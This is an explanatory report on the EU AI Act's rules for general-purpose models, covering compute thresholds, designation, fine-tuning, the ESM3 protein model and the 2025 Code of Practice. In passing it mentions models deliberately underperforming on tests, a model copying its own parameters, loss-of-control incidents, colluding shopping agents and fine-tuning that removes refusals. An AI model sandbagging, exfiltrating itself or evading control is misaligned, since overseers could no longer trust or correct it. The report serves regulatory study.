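If the developer of the language model inside the hiring tool plans a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP, it must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass that threshold, which it can know before training ends. It then writes the documentation and the public summary, and has testers check whether the model helps with, say, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. If it does, the developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse such requests or monitor how customers use it. The developer has these duties whether or not anyone will use the model to hire people.

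A firm that buys access to a general purpose model and builds a hiring tool on it is still the provider of a high-risk system, and its duties follow from the tool's purpose. It can now ask the model's developer about the model's limitations, such as which languages it handles badly, in order to meet those duties.

If the tool ranks applicants with Muslim names lower, the firm must deal with the problem under the high-risk rules. The developer must describe the model's known limitations, but Article 55 requires it to reduce the bias only if the bias counts as a systemic risk, which is doubtful. The final Act therefore puts most of the work on the firm, even when the bias comes from the model.

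The two sets of duties also take effect at different times. The developer's duties, which include explaining its model to the firm, began in August 2025. As of December 2026, the firm's duties, which include testing its hiring tool, have not begun. A regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules after delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

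If the developer sold its own hiring tool, it would have both sets of duties. Under Recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own product and sells that product. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules for models by never offering the model separately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a hiring firm that trains the developer's model further can also become a provider of the modified model, but only in exceptional cases.

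### Is the Act still risk-based?

Kutterer sees "no substantial deviation" from the risk-based approach. In her account, the original tiers were based on whether a particular use was high-risk, and the compromise added systemic risk as a category for dangers that by their nature are not limited to one use. She compares the result with the graduated duties of the Digital Services Act. She also finds the transparency duties for ordinary models consistent with the 2021 proposal, because the Commission had already wanted suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them. The strictest rules affect a small number of companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models.

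She does find inconsistencies. A company that builds a high-risk product on a narrow model, trained for one task, has no equivalent of Article 53 to rely on and must obtain information about the model by contract, although narrow models can also be trained on biased data. Some narrow models may also have dangerous capabilities, as did the drug-discovery model that researchers turned towards chemical weapons. That model performs one kind of task, so it would probably not count as general-purpose, and its use is not on the high-risk list.

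Critics object that a model's capability is not the same as its risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the amount of computation used in training measures neither. Friedl and Gil Gasiola criticize an "inadequate techno-centric twist" that puts technical specifications ahead of social impact. They estimate that the computation threshold would have covered fewer than a handful of models in early 2024, leaving many very capable ones in the lower tier.

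A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM had proposed basing the upper tier on a model's demonstrated impact on society. It suggested measures such as the number of applications built on the model, how many of those are high-risk, and how many users they have in total. Because developers of open models cannot count downloads reliably, it proposed that companies declare which open models their products use, as scientific papers cite earlier work. The AI Office would set the threshold and change it as needed. Under this scheme, a mediocre model used in 5,000 hiring tools could face closer scrutiny than a far more capable model with ten customers.

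The reply is that a regulator can observe a model's capability before anyone knows its uses. At release a model has no users and no applications, so every measure on Stanford's list is zero. By the time the numbers rise, somebody may already have used the model for an attack, or thousands of people may have downloaded it. But the developer knows at release how much computation it has used and can test what the model can do. Spain's November draft gave a similar justification in its definition of models with systemic risk, saying that their outputs "may not be known and understood" at release. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, traces the problem to product safety law, which worked well for toasters and toys because they have narrow purposes.

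This reply is convincing for rare and severe harms. Capability is a reasonable way to decide who must investigate, even though it does not prove that a model is dangerous. A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The cost is also proportionate, since the Commission estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, and a few months of safety testing add comparatively little. In this sense the Act remains risk-based, although it has dropped the 2021 assumption that risk depends on use alone.

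The reply is weaker for moderate harms that a popular model spreads widely. Kutterer describes a study for the Commission on Russian disinformation, which treated systemic risk as a combination of severity and reach, so more dangerous content needs a smaller audience to pose a systemic risk. The Act handles severe harms well. For moderate harms, the Commission can designate a popular model based on its number of business users and end users, but the provider then only has to manage risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Stanford's measures would suit moderate harms better, because these harms build up as the model is used, which leaves time to take the measurements.

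High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, which causes another difficulty. A model that can help make a nerve agent today may be far behind the leaders in three years. If the Commission then raised the threshold, the model could drop into the lower tier even though its instructions would be just as dangerous. The Commission says that the category may change partly because society adapts to more advanced models. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find, but people do not become resistant to nerve agents.

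## Which models are covered: the compute thresholds and their review

Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, largely determines whether the model counts as general-purpose and, if so, whether it belongs in the upper tier for models with systemic risk. The Act sets the threshold for the upper tier at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before developers' duties began, set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

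### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes little that a developer can measure. The Commission did not think it feasible to list the tasks such a model must be able to perform, so it chose a two-part indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

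The threshold comes from the Act's billion-parameter rule of thumb. The Commission estimated that eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP each to train. Its consultation paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation and final versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

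The condition about output is based on the idea that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. Models that play chess or forecast the weather therefore do not meet the condition, however much compute their training used.

The European Commission excludes a speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 FLOP because it is too narrow, even though it passes both parts of the test. It excludes a model that only generates songs for the same reason. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

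### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, the guidelines use a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs fewer operations.

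Suppose the language model inside the hiring tool has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model but below the threshold for the upper tier, which it would have passed at about 24 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the upper-tier threshold. Two Meta models are close to these examples. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, puts Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Llama 3 70B at just under 10^25 FLOP.

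A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours of use, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Either way, the estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

For the upper tier, developers must count nearly all computation that improves the model, including later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). If they use another model to write private training examples, they must count the computation used to write all of them, including those they throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Further training by the same developer adds to the original model's total even after release, so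 a model already on the market can enter the upper tier.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the upper tier. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. A developer that expects to pass the threshold must give its estimate to two significant figures in the notification due within two weeks, and explain its method. One that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total.

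The developer can contest the classification in the same notification. It may argue that the model will not match the most advanced models, using benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller versions, or that the model has high-impact capabilities but exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Safeguards do not support the second argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk rather than proof that there is none. The developer must provide the evidence, and the upper tier's duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

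Legal scholars disagree with parts of this reading. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that to fall in the upper tier, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. The Commission agrees that a model can have such capabilities without posing systemic risk, but it treats these cases as exceptions for the developer to prove, so the two readings differ in practice over who must produce the evidence.

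Developers will probably rely more on the first argument, which becomes easier to make as the leading models improve. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, almost 13 times as much as the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. A company that finished the example model in December 2026 could plausibly say that it did not match the most advanced models.

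### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a general-purpose model in the upper tier by designating it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
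- the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Only one of these criteria concerns compute. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore enter the upper tier if it proved unusually good at working alone, although its training compute is too low for the presumption. Its provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

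### Companies that modify someone else's model

The firm with the hiring tool might fine-tune the model on old job applications. The Act does not specify when such a firm becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission considers that this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under its guidelines, an indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

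If the firm trains the 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens, it uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training compute. The firm is still the provider of a high-risk hiring tool, but it does not become the provider of a general-purpose AI model. For that, it would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, far more text than any collection of job applications.

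| | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One third of it | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Extra training tokens that reach one third | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Threshold if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Extra training tokens that reach this threshold | 79 billion | 1.4 trillion |

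The last two rows apply if the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original figure. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this fallback threshold is 63 times lower than the normal one, so a firm planning a large modification has good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

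A company that passes the threshold by modifying an ordinary model only has to document its own changes and data. If the original model was in the upper tier, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and manage the model's systemic risks.

The one-third rule sensibly spares the hiring firm from writing a copyright policy for a model it barely changed, but it can also exempt people who make small, dangerous changes. Someone could download the 400-billion-parameter model and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples so that it stops refusing questions about nerve agents. This would change the model's systemic risk, but it would use such a small fraction of the original compute that the person would probably not count as a provider.

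The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". An October study from the Commission's science service (Joint Research Centre, 2025) proposes judging modified models by how their behaviour changes. That would handle the nerve agent example better, but small firms would have to test every model they modify to find out whether the rules apply to them.

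### How well compute predicts risk

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls training compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Early measurement is the most important advantage, because some of the upper tier's duties begin before release. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the best one available.

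Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability, and Epoch AI's work gives a rough idea of how imperfect. When developers don't publish enough information, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but training had taken only 7.9 × 10^24, so the model performed like one above the 10^25 threshold despite being below it. Compute is therefore useful for telling very large models from small ones, but much less useful for comparing models close to the threshold.

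Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Distillation adds to the problem because a small model can learn from a very large one, and the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total.

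A model can also improve by using more compute when it answers a question. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering, and they often do better when they have more time to do so. A customer who pays for longer reasoning can therefore get better answers without any change in the model's training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

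The Brussels regulation think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the thresholds for measuring only one dimension and sees them as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technique. Designation partly addresses this criticism, since the Commission can designate an efficient model or a reasoning model that falls below the threshold. But the Commission must first identify the model and justify designating it, whereas the developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission. The Commission also cannot designate a dangerous model that is not general-purpose.

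### ESM3 as a test case

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a specialist model of this kind. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins. A user can enter part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. It comes in sizes of 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download a version of the smallest, but the other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

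The paper first assesses whether ESM3 could help someone carry out a biological attack. It divides such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. This judgement was subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. Other researchers cited in the paper think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale also removed data on viruses from the open model's training set. There is therefore little evidence that ESM3 itself is dangerous, but the legal question would be the same for a more dangerous successor.

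Qureshi and colleagues then compare ESM3 with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Other software can clearly build on ESM3, and even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters. It can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given shape and label a protein's function. But the Act does not specify whether several tasks within one science count as "a wide range of distinct tasks", and its recitals give models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples.

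ESM3 does not meet the output condition in the Commission's guidelines because it does not generate human language or turn text into images or video. It also resembles the models of "physical systems" that the Commission lists as examples outside the rules. The guidelines allow exceptions, so this does not settle the matter, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

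ESM3 is below 10^25 FLOP, so only designation could place it in the upper tier. The paper notes that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But a general language model can also read and write gene sequences, so the mention does not show that lawmakers wanted to cover models that handle only such sequences. In any case, only a general-purpose model can be designated, and ESM3 probably is not one.

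The paper makes a mistake about compute that affects its remedies. It says that even the smallest version, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, is far above the 10^23 threshold. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, links a figure of just over 10^24 to the 98-billion-parameter model. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters and a training set of 771 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the data. It would have needed more than 15 passes to reach 10^23. The version anyone can run without filters therefore probably fails both parts of the Commission's test.

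Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

1. The Commission could read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it.
2. It could revise the guidelines, for instance by dropping the language condition or adding a test for generality within a specialised field.
3. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose.
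4. The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. Dropping the language condition would cover the largest ESM3 model but probably not the open one, which would still be below 10^23 FLOP. A broad reading of "generality" could cover both, though the developer might well challenge it in court. Weather models that perform several kinds of forecast could then qualify too. Amending Article 51 would take longest, but it fits the problem best because a protein model's ability to help design a pathogen does not depend on whether it can also generate text.

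### How many models are above 10^25

When the Act was nearly finished, Friedl and Gil Gasiola expected fewer than a handful of models to pass the threshold. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably did, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Its list stops at mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

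Many of the upper-tier models in these figures are less advanced than the world's leading models, either because newer ones have overtaken them or because they come from companies some way behind the leaders. Their developers still have to manage systemic risks or persuade the Commission that there are none, and the Commission has to assess each argument.

### The review of the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief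 the member states that September.

In a Joint Research Centre study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend reviewing the compute threshold regularly with help from expert groups. Another of the Centre's studies, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from science, mathematics and programming benchmarks into one measure of capability and comparing each model with a reference model. This method would need updating every six months. A third study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, looks at risks such as bias that become systemic when a model is widely used.

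LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal Commission note listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave a lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold. The AI Omnibus did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's version of Article 51, consolidated on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a web page for developers, describes the threshold as "currently under review". No draft delegated act appears to be public as of early December 2026.

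Raising the threshold back to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Spain's November 2023 draft, would remove most of the models on Epoch AI's list. Of those with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above it. Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would be removed, which may help explain the French position.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would only briefly reduce the number of models above it. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, about as many as it had found above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. It expects more than 200 by the start of 2030. Any fixed threshold will need frequent changes, which supports the regular reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend.

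A higher threshold would also make designation more important, because capable but efficient models would more often fall below it. The Commission would have to find those models itself, and it has given the criteria for designating them a lower priority than the threshold. Until it is ready to designate models routinely, there is a good case for keeping the threshold fairly low and deciding quickly when a developer shows that its model is no longer among the most advanced. Some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, but they would at least have to tell the Commission what they were training.

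## The 2025 Code of Practice and the choice of which systemic risks to manage

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which risks to address, which tests to use or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts supplied much of this detail in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must manage, but each signatory decides how much of each risk is acceptable.

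### Why lawmakers left the details to a code

EU product law usually relies on technical standards for details of this kind. Standards take years to write, and in 2023 there was no EU standard for testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Lawmakers instead gave the AI Office the job of organising a code under Article 56, because tests written into the Act would have needed amending whenever they went out of date. According to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must ensure that the code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If no code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

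The Commission appointed outside experts to lead the drafting. The chairs for the safety chapter were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts published three drafts before the final text and took comments through surveys and workshops (*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission had planned to publish the final version by 2 May 2025 but missed that date, which led to speculation about industry lobbying, according to Khutsishvili's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025).

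The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

### What a signature does

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether it does. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must explain how it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories are also expected to face smaller fines.

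The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for official European standards, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, overstates the Code's effect when it says that following the Code creates this presumption. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

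Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, but then they have to prove compliance with the corresponding duties in another way.

### Who has signed

The first list of signatories, from 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Most of the large developers, including Anthropic, are still on the list. The companies no longer on it are small, and the page gives no reason for their absence.

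Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the signatories either. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the safety chapter, because many of them have no model in the upper tier. The absence of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek matters more, because all three have published powerful models that they cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them.

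### One risk from framework to incident report

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the compute example turns out to be good at finding flaws in software. If its developer has signed the safety chapter, the developer has to take the following steps.

The developer first needs a **framework**, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets the points during training at which the developer will run quick tests, such as each time the training compute doubles. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the framework at least once a year after release.

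In the identification step, the developer must include cyberattacks because they are one of the four compulsory risks. The Code defines this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them possible for people who previously lacked the skill. The developer must write scenarios for it, such as one in which a criminal group with little expertise uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a power company's software and write a program that exploits it.

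**Analysis** starts with information that does not depend on the model, such as past attacks and the abilities of competing models. The developer then tests its own model. Testers must try to get the best performance out of it, at least as good as the criminals in the scenario could get, and must guard against the model deliberately doing badly. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough time for most tests.

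Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer then uses all this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, but a word such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

The developer then makes a **decision on acceptability**. For cyberattacks it must have defined tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company could, for example, use these three:

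1. The model explains known software flaws to a beginner.
2. It helps an amateur exploit them.
3. It breaks into a well-defended company network without help.

If the model reaches the second tier, the developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in the tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

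For **mitigation**, the developer could give access only to vetted security firms, or rely on safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The measures it chooses must withstand attempts to get around them. The developer must also protect the model from theft. Its defences should at least withstand insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Under the Code, possible insiders include the AI model itself, since it might try to copy its own parameters to another computer.

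The developer must send its **report to the AI Office** by the day of release, although a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that justification invalid, and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. It must update the report if the justification no longer holds, for example because customers have connected the model to new tools, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

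After release, the developer has to look for **serious incidents** and report them. The deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
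| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

If the criminals in the scenario permanently damaged the power company's control system, the developer would therefore have two days to report it. The duty applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that the model contributed. The developer must then send further reports at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of dealing with the incident.

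Much of this was already familiar to the companies. At least 12 of them had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, call the chapter a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe.

### Compulsory risks and risks to consider

Besides cyberattacks, every signatory must assess three risks. The first is that a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The third is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

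A signatory must also compile a list of other risks that might be systemic. The list has to draw on the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power, and non-consensual sexual images. The signatory then decides which risks on its list are systemic.

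| | The four compulsory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer consider the risk? | Yes | Yes, if it could come from the model and be systemic |
| Who decides whether it is systemic? | The Code | The developer |
| Full analysis and decision on acceptability? | Always | Only if the developer judges it systemic |
| Must the developer define tiers of capability? | Yes | Not if tiers are unsuitable for the risk |

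Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model ranks job applicants with Muslim names lower. The developer has to consider this risk because discrimination is among the Code's examples. But since much weaker models have shown the same bias, the developer can argue that the risk is not systemic and drop it without testing. The report must describe how the developer identified risks, which the AI Office can question, but the Code does not explicitly require a reason for each risk the developer drops.

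### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first two drafts of the Code, from late 2024, had a broader compulsory list that included large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a separate list of risks that companies might consider. The final text is a little stricter than the third draft, because signatories have to draw on the examples when they compile their own list.

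*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension in the negotiations between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted to give fundamental rights equal attention. It calls the result a compromise, but one where the compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and fundamental rights hardly appear outside the definition of manipulation.

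The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had already objected to the first draft. CDT (2024) argued that there was no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons compared with other technologies, so devoting a lot of effort to those risks would be "a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities". It also considered the risks of loss of control and loss of trust in the media too vague.

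Events have weakened this argument for two of the risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They wrote that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems in incidents involving loss of control. A developer that had followed CDT's priorities in 2024 would have been less prepared for these risks in 2026.

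It is still unclear whether discrimination should also have stayed on the list. The best argument for removing it is that bias also occurs in weak models, so it hardly fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, and that other laws deal with it, including anti-discrimination law and the high-risk rules for hiring tools. The arguments for keeping it are that the definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights, those high-risk rules do not yet apply, and only the developer can correct a biased model for all its customers at once.

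The Act's definition of systemic risk is probably why the Code left out ordinary bias, and a voluntary code could not have changed that definition. But an advanced model might discriminate in ways that a weaker one cannot. An AI agent that screens tenants could work out someone's religion from scattered traces online and act on it. That risk could well meet the definition, but unless the AI Office points it out, the Code relies on the developer to notice it.

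Khutsishvili objects more generally that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and neglects the institutions and social conditions that determine whether harm occurs. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the environment in which people use the model. But developers assess all of these themselves, and they know much less about a housing agency's procedures than about their own models.

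### How a new risk gets into the process

No list written in July 2025 could include every later danger, so the Code has several ways to add new risks. One is for developers to discover them. Developers must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, monitor the model after release, and take account of serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models.

The AI Office can also bring up a risk by writing to the developer or publishing a warning. The scientific panel that advises it can do the same, and so can other bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. Signatories must take this information into account when they compile their list.

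Suppose the AI Office publishes evidence that shopping agents from different companies have learned to keep prices high together. Price-fixing is not one of the four compulsory risks, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Code mentions collusion between AI systems as a source of risk, and economic security is among the Code's examples of what might be at stake. A signatory would have to put the risk on its list and judge whether it was systemic. If so, the signatory would have to write scenarios, test the model and decide whether the risk was acceptable, as it would for cyberattacks. If the evidence seriously undermined the signatory's last report, it would have to update that too.

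This is quick because it doesn't require amending the Code. But signatories only have to take the warning into account, and a developer could conclude that the risk was not systemic. To make a risk compulsory, the AI Office would have to change the Code, which it must review at least every two years. Even then, the change would not automatically bind existing signatories, because the Commission would invite them to sign the new version.

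Companies also may not find many new risks unprompted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Warnings from the AI Office may therefore matter more than the companies' own searches.

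### Who inside the company is responsible

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories must decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Measure 8.1, which covers responsibilities, needs the most clarification, according to the European Commission study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026. The study interprets the wording in light of its purpose and related law, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies a checklist.

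Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. A company can distribute them in a way that suits its structure, but it is presumed to comply if it follows this arrangement:

| Responsibility | Who has it | In the cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Supervises how the company handles the risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risk and the response to an attack |
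| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Carries out risk assessments and challenges the owners |
| Assurance | A chief auditor or similar, with an internal audit team | Tells the board whether the process works |

Banks divide responsibility in a similar way. The head of research has a strong interest in releasing the model, so someone without that interest has to assess the danger. But the risk officer does not have a veto. If the two disagree about a release, the Code lets the company decide whose view prevails, although its report to the AI Office must describe how it made the decision.

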